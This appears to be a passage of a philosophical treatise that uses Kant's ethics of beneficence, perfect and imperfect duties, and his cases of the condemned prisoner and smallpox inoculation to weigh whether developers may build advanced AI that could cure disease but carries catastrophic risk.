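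The catastrophic risk is a bigger problem, because nobody can decline it. Someone who turns down every treatment that AI produces will still die if the AI kills everyone. Some patients would accept the risk in return for a cure, but others might want a cure and not accept it on those terms. For anyone who would refuse, the combination of cure and risk resembles Kant's forced gift. A majority vote of the kind Häggström proposes might make a launch more legitimate, but it wouldn't make the launch a benefit to those who voted against it, because Kant's test depends on what each recipient counts as happiness.

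Kant also worries about the position a gift puts its recipient in. In a passage that Baron and Fahmy quote, he says that a rich man should hardly regard his giving as meritorious, since he sacrifices nothing. Kant adds that the rich man must avoid any appearance of putting the recipient in his debt, and that it's better still if he can give in secret. Kant is much harsher about the serf, writing that relying on a master's kindness under such conditions would be throwing away one's humanity.

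People who lost their wages to AI and lived on payments from an AI company would depend on its goodwill. They wouldn't be serfs, because the company would have no legal power over them, but it could make them feel their dependence. Abundance would fit Kant's view better if people had a legal right to their share.

Kant's most radical doubt concerns the source of the benefactor's wealth. He thinks some people can afford to be generous mostly because unjust governments have favoured them, and that the resulting inequality is why others need their help. He asks whether such help deserves to be called beneficence. Baron and Fahmy read him as hinting that much of what the affluent do for others is really a matter of justice.

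This matters most for treatments that already exist. If a company's owners profited from an injustice that keeps a patient from getting a drug, they owe her the drug and shouldn't present it as a gift. Likewise, a company that unjustly deprives people of their livelihoods owes them the support it then offers. Incurable diseases are different, since nobody can withhold a cure that doesn't exist, though injustice may help explain why researchers neglected a disease of the poor.

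Helping the sick may be a matter of justice for some patients, which would make the duty to help them strict. A supporter of building AI might then argue that there are strict duties on both sides. But these patients have a claim to a fair share of existing medicine and wealth. It is much harder to see how justice could entitle them to have somebody build a particular technology, especially one that endangers people who have done them no injustice.

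### When helping stops being optional

Latitude about when to help seems wrong when somebody is drowning. If I could easily pull a stranger out of a river, it would be monstrous to walk on because I gave to charity last week. Kantians who discuss such emergencies generally agree that I must help, but they give different reasons.

Simon Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, distinguishes a duty, which is a general principle, from the obligations it creates in particular situations. The duty to help remains wide, because a person can pass up many chances to help and still do everything morality demands. But suppose you collapse in front of me and I could easily save your life by calling an ambulance. If I choose not to, nobody could seriously believe I am committed to helping people in need. Hope, who credits the idea to Marcia Baron, concludes that a wide duty can still oblige me to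 act in a particular case.

Hope denies that an emergency turns the wide duty into a strict one by Kant's test, because it doesn't make a world without help any harder to conceive. He also denies that the victim has a right to be rescued. He imagines three people stranded on separate rocks in a rising tide, and a rescuer who has time to save only two. A rescuer who saves two does exactly what morality requires and doesn't wrong the third. Hope concludes that the third had no right to rescue, and so neither did the other two. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because someone could reply that each had a right to be rescued if possible, and that rescuing all three wasn't possible.

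Other Kantians think that a separate duty applies in emergencies. Saunders and colleagues report that Barbara Herman argued in 1984 that aid in nearby life-and-death situations doesn't fall under beneficence. In 2021 she suggested dividing beneficence into help for victims of injustice, duties to people in one's vicinity, and humanitarian help for strangers. In *Duties and Choices in Philanthropic Giving*, Hill also attributes to Kant both a general duty to promote happiness and a more stringent duty to help people in distress when one easily can. So Hill, the leading defender of wide latitude, doesn't think it excuses someone who walks past the river.

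Karen Stohr explains the obligation through the helper's attitude in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid* (2011). She argues that beneficence includes a narrow duty never to be indifferent to other people as beings who set ends. I can often decline to help someone without being indifferent to them, but I must help when that is the only way to avoid indifference. Violetta Igneski, in *Perfect and Imperfect Duties to Aid* (2006), focuses on how definite the situation is. If a particular person is in danger in a river and there is a specific thing I can do to save them, I have nothing left to choose. With world poverty, I still have to decide whom to help, how and when.

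But the same kind of rescue can become optional if enough people need rescuing. Douglas Portmore, in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, adapts a case in which hundreds of shallow ponds lie near your home, each with a drowning child. Saving a child costs you $200, and whenever one drowns or reaches safety, another takes its place. Portmore calls the chance to save a single drowning child on an ordinary day a "golden opportunity", and each rescue among the ponds only a "favourable opportunity". You must save enough children over your life to count as caring about people in need, but you don't have to save any particular child.

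### The patient and the person in the river

An AI developer may seem to be in the same position toward a person with an incurable disease as a passer-by is toward a drowning person. The sick person and the drowning person will both die without help, and the developer might be able to help the sick person.

Distance probably matters little, even if the patient lives on another continent. Baron and Fahmy note that distant people are much easier to help today than in Kant's time, and for Igneski a definite need can be far away. Herman's duties to people in one's vicinity would apply less easily. The bigger difference is the number of patients. A great many people are dying at any moment, and many laboratories, drug companies and charities could help some of them, so the developer's situation is much more like the ponds than like a single drowning child. The number of people dying makes the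 need more serious, but it also leaves more choice about whom to help and how.

The passer-by can also be fairly sure that a rescue will work, whereas the developer has only a forecast. Even if Amodei is right about how soon AI could cure most major diseases, a patient with two years to live may well die first. Uncertainty doesn't remove the duty to try. Someone on the riverbank with a rope should throw it even if it will probably fall short, but throwing a rope doesn't endanger anybody else.

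The comparison between the passer-by and the developer of advanced AI is weakest on the risk to other people. The passer-by gets wet and loses half an hour. The developer spends money and years of work, which a wide duty can certainly require, but also puts everyone else at risk. At 6:393 Kant writes of sacrificing part of *my* welfare for others, but he doesn't mention sacrificing a third person's.

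Suppose a ferry captain can reach a drowning man only by steering across a reef while her passengers sleep. If the ferry might well sink, it would be unfair to call her indifferent for staying in deep water. If the danger were tiny, most of us would expect her to cross the reef. So the comparison with rescue depends on how much risk one may impose on others, which the duty to help doesn't specify.

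Finally, the passer-by already has the means of rescue, while the developer has neither the cure nor the AI system that might find it. The developer is more like an engineer who might invent a lifeboat. If that engineer spends her career on bridges instead, she hasn't left a particular person to drown, though a strict reader of Kant would ask what duty led her to choose bridges.

The comparison with drowning would be apt if a company's AI had already found a cure and the company withheld it because publishing it would be a nuisance. The company would know what to do and could do it easily, so its refusal would be hard to explain except by indifference. Hope, Stohr and Igneski could all condemn that refusal. But none of their accounts implies that a developer has the same obligation to build a dangerous system that might find a cure later. This leaves open whether a halt would wrong the sick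 in some other way.

### Whether the end dictates the means

Supporters of building advanced AI have another argument, based on Kant's claim in the *Groundwork* that anyone who wills an end also wills, insofar as they are rational, the indispensable means in their power. If we must will the end of curing disease, and only advanced AI can cure some diseases, it seems to follow that we must will advanced AI.

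When Kant describes the duty as one that "commands not the means" but the end itself, he is explaining why the command is unconditional. He doesn't say that people may adopt an end and ignore the means to it.

Fulfilling the duty to help others may not require advanced AI. Medicine has cured many diseases without it, and researchers may be able to find many of the remaining cures in safer ways. Even if only advanced AI could cure a certain disease, Kant requires people to pursue the happiness of others, which is a much broader end than any one cure. They can pursue it by relieving the pain of those who have the disease, or by working on a disease that they can treat safely.

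The principle about means also can't make a wrong act permissible. If I could raise money for a friend in need only by making a lying promise, I would have to help in some other way or not at all.

Beneficence can require a developer to make a real commitment to relieving disease. Portmore quotes Herman's general point that imperfect duties place requirements directly on ends and "only indirectly on actions". The founder with the free research team would fail in this duty if she talked about cures to attract investors but never put people or money into finding any. She could, however, shelve the powerful system, put the team on the drug search, and still do what the duty requires.

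## Whether a strict duty always defeats a wide one

The objection to building advanced AI assumes that a strict duty always prevails over a wide duty when the two conflict. Abdallah Salam calls this the priority claim in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations* (2014). He concludes that Kant believed it, but that nothing in Kant's distinction between the two kinds of duty supports it. If he is right, opponents of advanced AI can't just cite Kant and need their own argument for it.

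### What Kant said about priority

Kant's plainest statement of the claim comes from his 1793–94 lectures on ethics. According to notes taken by Johann Friedrich Vigilantius, he said that "imperfect duties always succumb to perfect ones" (27:537 in the standard German edition). His example is a man who has set money aside to pay a debt. A friend who once did the man a kindness falls into distress and could use the money. The creditor is rich, and the man would come to no harm by not paying him now. Kant still says the man must pay, because a debt binds absolutely, unlike gratitude.

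The exact wording may not be Kant's, since *Kant in the Classroom*, a guide to his lectures, lists these notes as a handwritten copy from the late 1800s. But Kant made the same point in his own copy of a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten, where he noted that perfect duties have "the upper hand" wherever the two kinds conflict.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that people learning to judge actions should distinguish the "essential" duties that others' rights give us from the "nonessential" duties that their needs give us (5:159). Simon Hope, in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, explains that we may never pass over an essential duty but may occasionally pass over a nonessential one. This is weaker than the claim that a strict duty always defeats a wide one, because a duty that we may occasionally pass over could still win some conflicts. But the contrast suits the objection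 to building AI. A patient needs a cure that doesn't exist yet but hardly has a right to it, whereas the people whom a developer endangers may well have a right against him.

### The murderer at the door

The most famous evidence is Kant's 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, a reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant. Constant had criticized a German philosopher for claiming that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing is hiding in our house. Constant thought an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

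Kant accepts the accusation and defends the prohibition. Suppose the householder says that his friend isn't home, but the friend has just slipped out unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thinks a court could hold the householder responsible for the death, however unforeseeable it was. He is almost as hard on a servant in *The Metaphysics of Morals* who, on his master's orders, tells a caller that the master is out. The master escapes and commits a serious crime, which a guard would otherwise have prevented by arresting him. Kant holds that the servant shares the guilt.

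Jens Timmermann writes in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* (2025) that Kant's essay has done more than anything else he wrote to scare students off his moral theory. Interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

Salam treats the essay as the clearest application of the priority claim, since the householder has a perfect duty not to lie and an imperfect duty to help his friend. But Kant argues there that every lie wrongs humanity in general, because it weakens the trust that contracts depend on. He doesn't compare kinds of duty, so someone could reject his argument and keep the priority claim. The lectures are therefore better evidence that Kant held the claim, even though the essay is better known.

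Some Kantians try to avoid Kant's conclusion that the householder may not lie to the murderer. Christine Korsgaard argues that his ban on lying belongs to an ideal world, and that we need special principles for dealing with evil, much as states need laws of war. Salam replies that this makes Kant's ethics irrelevant just when we need it most. Korsgaard's exception wouldn't help the benefits argument anyway, because it covers dealings with evildoers, such as the murderer who is trying to make the householder an accomplice. A disease isn't an evildoer, and neither are the people a developer would endanger to cure it.

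### Stronger and weaker grounds

Kant calls a collision of duties inconceivable (6:224), because he defines a duty as a morally necessary act, and two opposite acts can't both be necessary at once. But grounds of obligation can conflict. These are considerations that support a duty but may not be enough to create one. When two grounds conflict, only the stronger one creates a duty.

In the case of the debt, the friend's distress is a ground for giving him the money, but the man's only duty is to pay the creditor. Similarly, if the ground against imposing a catastrophic risk is stronger than the ground for curing the sick, a developer who refuses to build the system doesn't break a duty to the sick, because he had a serious reason to build it but not a duty.

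This way of talking might suggest that people should weigh the grounds afresh in each case. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held such a view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought that keeping promises, helping people and not injuring them are "prima facie" duties, meaning that each is a duty unless something more important opposes it. When these duties conflict, Ross said, we have to study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which matters most, though he warned that it will never be more than an opinion.

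Ross's view would still restrict developers. Philosophy Now's *When Worlds moral and causal Collide* points out that he considered the duty not to injure people more stringent than the duty to do them good. But he would have allowed a great enough good to outweigh an injury. The article objects that if moral rules can conflict and we have no way of ranking them, they are no more reliable than judging every situation from scratch. This objection matters for AI because the people weighing the duties may also own shares in the company.

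Salam considers whether Kant secretly agreed with Ross. The passage at 6:224 doesn't settle this, since Kant says only that one of the two grounds is insufficient. Elsewhere in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant counts suicide as a breach of a perfect duty, but he asks whether Frederick the Great did wrong by carrying poison into battle so that no captor could use him to extort a ransom from his country, and whether a man with rabies did wrong by killing himself for fear of harming others in his madness. Kant answers neither question, which is odd if perfect duties always prevail.

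Salam answers with other passages, including one from the Vigilantius notes about a witness whose testimony will hurt his father or benefactor. Kant says that gratitude and family ties are mere grounds here, and that the witness must tell the truth. The open questions are also weaker evidence than they look. When Kant asks whether it is *murdering oneself* to leap to certain death to save one's country, he is asking what counts as suicide. He could leave that question open and still believe that nothing justifies suicide. In a passage that Edwards (2026) quotes, Kant says that ethics unavoidably raises questions of judgment because imperfect duties allow latitude, but evidently perfect duties need judgment too. Similarly, a supporter of AI could accept that the duty not to endanger people always prevails but deny that imposing a very small risk violates it.

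Other Kantians differ over how far a theory can settle such conflicts in advance. In *Kantian Dilemmas* (2013), Timmermann agrees that Kant leaves no room for genuine dilemmas, but he finds it difficult to say in theory what makes one ground stronger than another. He adds that the losing ground can still explain why a person who acted rightly feels regret. Thomas Hill allows that a Kantian theory may not tell people what to do in every case. Barbara Herman, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), treats Kant's test as a source of presumptions against certain kinds of act. A person can rebut the presumption against deceit, for example, but not just by showing that the deceit would serve his own interests. On an approach like hers, a company couldn't justify endangering people by pointing to its profits, but it might try to by pointing to the lives it would save.

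### Why Salam rejects the priority claim

Salam counts twelve ways in which Kant distinguishes perfect from imperfect duties, and rejects nine as untenable. The three he keeps are that imperfect duties leave latitude, that they allow exceptions, and that they prescribe ends instead of acts. He looks for an argument that perfect duties always take priority over imperfect ones in nearly all twelve, including most of those he rejected, and finds none that works.

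Timmermann offers one argument that a strict duty always defeats a wide one. Kant tests a maxim by whether we can conceive of it as a universal law and whether we can will it as one. A maxim that fails the first test also fails the second. So the maxim of a person who breaks a strict duty fails both tests, while the maxim of a person who never helps anyone fails only the second. Salam replies that a man with two bullets through his heart is no more dead than a man with one. That seems right, because Kant uses the tests to rule maxims out, and failing one is enough.

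Another possible argument starts from the fact that the state may enforce many strict duties. Salam imagines someone who can either repay a penny to a rich man or give £1 million to the poor, but not both. The law requires the repayment, yet giving the million pounds seems at least permissible. This is close to Kant's case of the rich creditor, and here Salam's verdict is much more believable than Kant's.

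The most tempting argument Salam considers for the view that a strict duty always defeats a wide one appeals to inclinations, or desires. On the permissive reading of Kant, the founder with the free research team may choose the video game over the drug search just because she would enjoy it, but she may not break a promise for that reason. So her promise outranks her enjoyment and her enjoyment outranks the drug search, which seems to imply that a promise outranks the drug search.

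But her enjoyment doesn't outrank the duty to help others. She is allowed to make the game only because that duty lets her help at other times. Salam explains that an inclination can displace a particular helpful act but never the duty itself, so the argument depends on a ranking that doesn't exist.

The remaining arguments fail for a similar reason. We can't tell which of two duties matters more just from knowing that one concerns an act and the other an end, because that depends on the particular act and end. Even if Kant means that we may make exceptions to imperfect duties for the sake of perfect ones, this shows only that we *may* put the perfect duty first, whereas the priority claim is that we must.

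### Salam's weaker rule

Salam still finds the distinction useful. He defends what he calls the privilege claim, which holds that a strict duty sometimes overrides a wide duty and that a wide duty never overrides a strict one. In all other conflicts the two are equally strong, and a person may choose between them but must fulfil at least one. A householder who lies to the murderer and then hands over his friend anyway has no excuse, because he has fulfilled neither.

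Salam infers the freedom to choose from Kant's view that people may do whatever no moral law commands or forbids. Kant makes fun of the "fantastically virtuous" person who sees a moral question in whether to eat meat or fish. Salam reasons that if two duties are equally strong, they don't determine which one a person must follow, so the person may follow either.

Salam asks three questions to determine whether a person has this freedom. If any answer favours the strict duty, the person must follow that duty. The last column of the table extends his questions to AI.

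| Question | The strict duty prevails if | Murderer at the door | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the help keep people alive or only make their lives better? | It would only make lives better | The householder may choose | The strict duty prevails over abundance but not over cures |
| Could another act of help take its place? | Yes | The householder may almost certainly choose | The answer depends on whether safer research is a good enough substitute |
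| Has the person already helped enough? | Yes | The answer depends on his past | The answer depends on the developer's past |

Salam distinguishes cures, which keep people alive, from abundance because people have to exist before anybody can improve their lives. Jones's calculations also separated the two, but for a different reason. On either view, a developer who can promise only economic growth has a poor case for endangering everyone.

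The question about substitutes matters most for AI. Salam imagines that I can save one person's life today by lying, or another person's life tomorrow without lying, but can't do both. He concludes that I must wait and not lie. By the same reasoning, a developer who could save as many lives through safe drug research as through a dangerous AI system would have to choose the drug research. But a supporter of building the AI system would say it could save vastly more people. Salam admits that he has no precise account of how similar two acts must be before one can replace the other, so he leaves the hardest part of the AI case open.

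The question about past help leads to strange results. Salam accepts that a householder who has already helped enough people must tell the murderer the truth, while one who has helped too few may lie. If we applied this to AI, a generous company would have to refrain from building a dangerous system that a stingy company would be allowed to build. No one who might die in the catastrophe would think this difference mattered. Salam thinks the distinction behind the question is flawed and includes it for completeness. He also doubts the distinction behind the question about keeping people alive, though he considers it partly workable.

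His argument that the two duties are sometimes equally strong has a deeper problem. He says that when someone is in distress, the duty to help becomes as inflexible as a strict duty, so it must have equal weight. But he has already argued, convincingly, that latitude doesn't tell us how important a duty is. Two duties that leave equally little latitude may therefore differ greatly in importance. A duty to return a borrowed pen by noon is as inflexible as a duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but it is much less important.

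Salam's case against the priority claim is more convincing than his case for the privilege claim. He also writes about individuals and leaves open how companies and countries should resolve conflicts between strict and wide duties. This gap is significant for AI because companies build the systems and governments would have to impose any ban.

### The argument from latitude

The best argument for putting strict duties first doesn't depend on Kant's authority or on the idea that they are more important. It depends on the different ways in which people fulfil the two kinds of duty:

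1. A person can fulfil a strict duty not to do something only by not doing it.
2. A person can fulfil a wide duty in many ways and at many times.
3. So someone who refrains from the forbidden act can usually fulfil both duties, while someone who does it has certainly broken one.
4. A person who can fulfil both duties ought to do so.
5. So when a forbidden act would help others, a person should normally refrain from it and help in another way.

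Suppose a doctor has promised to spend Saturday with her daughter and also wants to volunteer at a clinic sometime this month. If the clinic needs volunteers on both Saturday and Sunday, she should go on Sunday, because she can then keep her promise and still help patients. This doesn't require her to believe that promises matter more than patients.

Salam accepts this reasoning but denies it shows that one duty takes priority over the other. He would say the doctor hasn't ranked her duties, because she has avoided a conflict between them. That is true, but it usually makes no practical difference. A developer who can help the sick without endangering everyone ought to do so, whether or not we describe him as facing a conflict.

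The philosopher Daniel Statman goes further and claims that perfect and imperfect duties can never conflict. A perfect duty requires a particular act, while an imperfect duty allows a choice of acts, so a person can always satisfy both. Salam answers that every one of those acts might be incompatible with the perfect duty. If the clinic is open only on Saturdays and the doctor has promised every Saturday to her daughter, she can't volunteer there without breaking her promise. She can still help people elsewhere, but the argument from latitude weakens as those other opportunities disappear.

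### When the forbidden means is the only means

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year and only a dangerous AI system could ever cure it. The argument from latitude still has some force, because a developer who refuses to build the system can fulfil the duty of beneficence in other ways, such as relieving the patients' pain.

The developer's latitude may not fully answer the patients' complaint. On Timmermann's strict reading of Kant, someone who cares about the sick may treat saving a million lives a year as one option among many only if the other options are equivalent, and pain relief is hardly equivalent to a cure.

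In an even harder case from Salam, a dying man has a last chance to help someone with something important, though not a matter of life and death, and he can do it only by lying. If he doesn't help now, he can't make up for it later. Salam concludes that latitude gives the dying man no reason to put honesty first.

A defender of strict duties could reply that the dying man has no opportunity to help. Timmermann notes that we can always refrain from lying but don't always have an occasion to help. Someone alone on an island doesn't fail in beneficence, and perhaps neither does someone who could help only by doing wrong. The dying man can still wish the other person well, regret that he can't do more, and remain as committed to helping people as ever.

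This reply is circular. The islander has nobody to help, whereas the dying man can help someone by lying. We can discount this opportunity only if we already assume that the duty not to lie prevails over the duty to help. The argument from latitude can't justify that assumption, so it fails when a person can bring about a great good only by forbidden means and has no adequate substitute.

Examples are more useful here than general principles, though they don't all support the same answer. It seems permissible to leave a penny owed to a rich man unpaid in order to give £1 million to the poor. Most people also think that a householder may lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Both judgments would be mistaken if every strict duty had absolute priority.

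Now suppose the householder is hiding two friends and can save them only by sending the murderer next door, where a stranger is asleep. Two people would live and one would die, but sending him there still seems plainly wrong. The murderer has little ground to complain about being lied to, since he wants the truth only in order to kill, but the stranger has done nothing to lose her claim against the householder.

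So whether a strict duty prevails seems to depend on what it protects. Urgent need can outweigh a debt of a penny to a rich man, but it is much harder to justify sacrificing an innocent person's life to benefit others. Salam similarly says we need to know something substantive about two duties before we can rank them. The people a developer endangers are like the sleeping stranger, not the murderer, so the most famous counterexample to the priority claim does little to justify endangering them.

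But the householder would be sending a killer to someone he knows is at home. If the house next door were almost certainly empty, it would be much less obvious that he had to let his friends die. Developers don't intend a catastrophe and may think it unlikely, so the example can't by itself show that they must not take the risk.

### What the objection to building still needs

The objection doesn't need the priority claim in its general form, which would commit its defenders to paying the rich man's penny. They could replace it with two narrower premises:

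- When people can fulfil a wide duty without doing what a strict duty forbids, they must comply with the strict duty.
- Developers can fulfil the duty of beneficence without imposing the catastrophic risk.

The argument from latitude supports the first premise, and even Salam accepts the reasoning behind it. The second premise is plausible for most developers, who could work on narrower medical tools or give money to existing treatments. It becomes harder to defend as the benefits of the dangerous system grow, because the alternatives then look less like substitutes. To forbid building even a uniquely beneficial system, a defender must add that innocent people's claim not to be endangered is stronger than other people's claim to be helped. The case of the sleeping stranger supports this, but only when the harm is nearly certain and the number of people is small.

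If that further claim fails, Salam's privilege claim would still not give a developer a *duty* to build the system, since on his view a wide duty never overrides a strict one. But developers need only permission, because the objection is that they may not build. If the two duties were equally strong, they would have that permission.

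## Kant's own medical cases: experiments on the condemned and smallpox inoculation

Kant considered two cases in which medicine puts a person's life at risk. In the first, physicians want to experiment on a condemned prisoner, which Kant rejected outright. In the second, a healthy person considers inoculation against smallpox. Kant never decided whether this was permissible, although he accepted that the disease was more dangerous than the inoculation.

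### The condemned prisoner

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a medical college asking a court to spare a criminal sentenced to death if he agrees to dangerous experiments and survives them. The physicians would learn something useful to everyone, and the prisoner would gain a chance of living. Kant says that a court would reject the proposal with contempt, because justice ceases to be justice if it can be bought at any price (6:332).

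The proposal resembled what physicians actually did. Hervé (2024), in *Kant à l'épreuve de l'inoculation de la petite vérole*, quotes Grégoire Chamayou, who has written a history of experiments on human beings. Chamayou describes how physicians first tried new procedures on people whose lives were considered to have little value, such as condemned prisoners, orphans and prostitutes, and the rest of society then benefited from the results.

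Kant's stated objection concerns the court's duty to impose the punishment that the crime deserves, rather than the physicians' use of the prisoner merely as a means. For murder, he thinks this punishment can only be death. Attila Ataner quotes him as saying that "there is no substitute that will satisfy justice", since even the most wretched life is nothing like death. A court that spared a murderer in return for medical knowledge would therefore fail to do justice.

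Kant had already warned against this kind of bargain. In a passage that Harper's reprinted in *Kant on the Price of Justice Foregone* (2007), he condemns anyone who searches "the snake coilings of the theory of happiness" for an advantage that would excuse a criminal from all or part of his punishment. If justice perishes, he adds, there is no longer any value in people living on earth.

This reason holds even if the prisoner agrees. In the proposal Kant describes, the prisoner does agree, and the court still refuses because the prisoner has no right to trade away the sentence.

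Someone could also object that a man facing execution can't freely agree to anything that might save him. Borges (2023), in *Kant e o teste de vacinas experimentais em seres humanos*, raises a similar worry about paying very poor people to take part in vaccine trials. Kant's objection is different. Suppose the physicians offered money to the prisoner's children instead, and the execution went ahead as scheduled. The court would have sold nothing, so Kant's reason would no longer apply. Anyone who still objected would have to argue that the experiments wronged the prisoner himself.

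The case therefore supports opponents of advanced AI less than it seems to. Kant refuses to give up a strict requirement for a medical benefit, but the requirement here is to punish the guilty. A closer parallel would be a judge who spared a company the penalty for an illegal and dangerous release because its next model might cure cancer. Kant would surely condemn the judge, but it doesn't follow that he would condemn a company for taking a risk that no law forbade.

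### The sailor and the storm

To inoculate a healthy person, a doctor took pus from a smallpox patient and deliberately infected them with it, hoping to cause a mild case that would protect them from a worse one. Vaccination, which the English physician Edward Jenner introduced at the end of the eighteenth century, used the much less dangerous cowpox instead. (Kant distrusted that too. One of his early biographers reports that he thought it brought people too close to animals.)

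According to Hervé, natural smallpox killed between 10% and 20% of the people who caught it, while inoculation killed between 1 in 50 and 1 in 400. So inoculation was between 5 and 80 times less deadly than the disease. But a person who refused it might never catch smallpox, so inoculation improved their chances of survival only if their risk of catching the disease was more than one in five, on the figures least favourable to inoculation, or more than one in eighty, on the most favourable.

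For children, the odds seem to have clearly favoured inoculation. *2020, o ano da peste* (Dutra 2021) reports figures that the Kant scholar Yvonne Unna collected. Smallpox killed between one in eight and one in five of the children who caught it, and up to half in an epidemic, whereas inoculation killed between one in 70 and one in 50. Smallpox caused between one in 14 and one in eight of all deaths in the eighteenth century, a figure that already takes into account people who never caught it. Unna believes that Kant knew such figures.

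Kant discusses inoculation in the Doctrine of Virtue, in the last of five questions that follow his condemnation of suicide (6:424). A man who decides to be inoculated risks his life in order to preserve it. Kant compares him with a sailor, "who at least does not arouse the storm to which he entrusts himself". The inoculated man brings the disease on himself, and Kant thinks this makes his position far more doubtful. Kant asks whether inoculation is permitted but does not answer.

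The comparison is less damaging to inoculation than Kant suggests. Dutra points out that the sailor chooses to go to sea, perhaps only to make money, while the inoculated man didn't create the epidemic he is trying to escape. Eriksen (2013), in *Cure or Protection?*, adds that for most of the eighteenth century people regarded smallpox as unavoidable and inoculation as the safest way to get through it. On that view, the inoculated man would look more like a sailor who has to make the crossing and picks the calmest week.

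Kant's readers disagree about whether he should have approved of smallpox inoculation. Mark Timmons argues that a death from inoculation wouldn't be suicide, since the person doesn't intend to die. Unna thinks inoculation is wrong however good the odds, because someone who risks their life for their own happiness uses themselves merely as a means. Dutra suggests that Kant left the question open because the evidence of his time was inconclusive, and that the safety of modern vaccines would now settle it in favour of vaccination. He notes that Kant allows opium and brandy as medicines despite their effects on the mind, which looks like weighing a benefit against a harm.

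Dutra's explanation is less convincing because Kant later returned to the subject. He granted then that inoculation was the safer course but still couldn't say whether it was right.

### Juncker's letters and Kant's drafts

In August 1799 a young count, Fabian Emil zu Dohna, wrote to Kant about his fiancée, who had never had smallpox. A nineteen-year-old woman in the family had died of it, and the fiancée had decided to be inoculated. Dohna thought this was lawful, because waiting might expose her to a worse infection at a more dangerous time. But he used the Doctrine of Virtue as his handbook, and Kant's question about inoculation had troubled him. He asked Kant what the moral law required, and promised to put off the inoculation for as long as he could. Schulting (2025) translates the letter in *Vaccination, Autonomy, and 'Moral Recklessness'*.

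Johann Christian Wilhelm Juncker, a professor of medicine at Halle, wanted to eradicate smallpox. Some of Kant's associates had publicly called inoculation immoral. Hervé recounts that Juncker wrote to several professors of philosophy, including Kant, in April 1799. Kant didn't reply. In June 1800 Juncker wrote again, asking whether Kant considered inoculation moral or immoral, and to what extent.

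Kant began a reply that year but never finished it, and only fragments survive (15:971–976). In one he suggests that Providence put smallpox and war into the world to stop states from becoming overcrowded. Hervé explains that for Kant, Providence was only a way of making sense of nature as if nature had a purpose. The suggestion is still hard to reconcile with the duty of beneficence in his own ethics, because if smallpox usefully kept numbers down, that would be a reason against curing it as well as against inoculation.

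Kant sees the problem more clearly elsewhere in the drafts, where he grants that leaving smallpox to nature is more dangerous than deliberately contracting it in order to recover more safely. He then asks whether anyone may put *other people* in either of these dangers, with or without their consent, for a physical or moral good that could not come about without the danger. He is thinking partly of children, who can't judge for themselves, but a developer of advanced AI faces almost the same question.

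Another late note, which Schulting quotes, helps to explain why Kant hesitated. In it he writes that the greatest danger in people's dealings with one another is wronging others, and that the "moral recklessness" in inoculation, meaning the danger of doing wrong, is clearly greater than the physical danger. Suppose a father has his daughter inoculated and she dies. Smallpox might have been more likely to kill her if he had waited, but then he wouldn't have given it to her. We can learn from the death rates which choice was safer for the girl, but not whether her father had the right to make it.

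The phrase "with or without their consent" is also revealing, because Kant can't simply treat consent as decisive, as a modern doctor would. He holds that people have a strict duty to preserve their own lives, so a man who consents to a deadly risk may be doing wrong himself, and the doctor's agreement doesn't change that. Consent may remove the patient's complaint against the doctor without making the treatment permissible.

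In one draft Kant leans towards permitting inoculation. He writes that war is not a permitted means but inoculation is, because the government urgently recommends it everywhere and so makes it unavoidable for each individual. Werner Euler, in *The art to keep healthy and to prolong human life*, takes this to mean that the law should require everyone to be inoculated. Schulting is more cautious, noting that the sentence is in quotation marks, so Kant may be copying someone else's opinion, and that a recommendation isn't a legal requirement.

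The quotation marks are a good reason to be cautious about attributing the argument to Kant. The point about recommendations is a weaker reason, since nobody would call something unavoidable if they could decline it. But the argument would be a poor one even if it were Kant's, because governments can recommend things that are wrong.

### Two readings of Kant's hesitation

Hervé and Schulting agree that Kant would have opposed compulsory inoculation. Both cite his view that a government that treats its citizens like children and decides for them how they should be happy is the greatest despotism imaginable. They disagree about whether good odds can help justify inoculation.

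Hervé thinks Kant's ethics has no room for comparing death rates, whether people are deciding for themselves or for others. She regards such comparisons as utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their results. If a state risked the lives of even a tiny part of its population to save the rest, she argues, it would turn the whole population into bodies of little worth, to be exchanged for knowledge and results. She also thinks Kant saw that a question about a whole population was too large for his usual method, which asks each person to judge their own case. In the drafts he refers the question to a "moral jurist", an expression Hervé finds nowhere else in his work. She takes it as a sign that he was looking for a kind of law between his theory of right and his theory of virtue.

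Schulting gives the facts about danger much more weight. He holds that people should assess the risks according to their own consciences, and that refusing a vaccine against a disease as deadly as Ebola would be immoral. But he thinks the state may restrict a person's freedom only to stop that person from hindering the freedom of others. He concludes that Kant's theory of right already rules out compulsory vaccination against Covid-19, the disease that prompted his essay.

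Schulting's approach makes better sense of Dohna's letter. Dohna's fiancée could hardly choose responsibly without considering which course was more likely to kill her. Hervé's charge of cheap bodies also leaves out that most people who accepted inoculation were improving their own chances. Parents whose daughter died of it had been trying to save her, not to exchange her for other people's children. The charge is much stronger where some people bear the danger and others get the benefit.

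But Schulting's view doesn't deal well with dangers that haven't yet caused harm. He says that the state may act only when a person demonstrably obstructs someone else's freedom, not because that person might do so later. Taken strictly, this rule would prevent a government from stopping an AI developer until the catastrophe had begun. Schulting doesn't apply it strictly himself, since he accepts that isolating people may be justified when a disease like Ebola threatens a large part of the population.

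### How far the comparison with AI goes

Opponents of advanced AI can't be certain that Kant would have rejected building it just because he couldn't approve of endangering others through inoculation, even when the odds were in its favour. He left the question of inoculation open, and his remarks about Providence give nobody else a reason to hesitate. But most of the differences between the two cases make AI harder to defend than inoculation.

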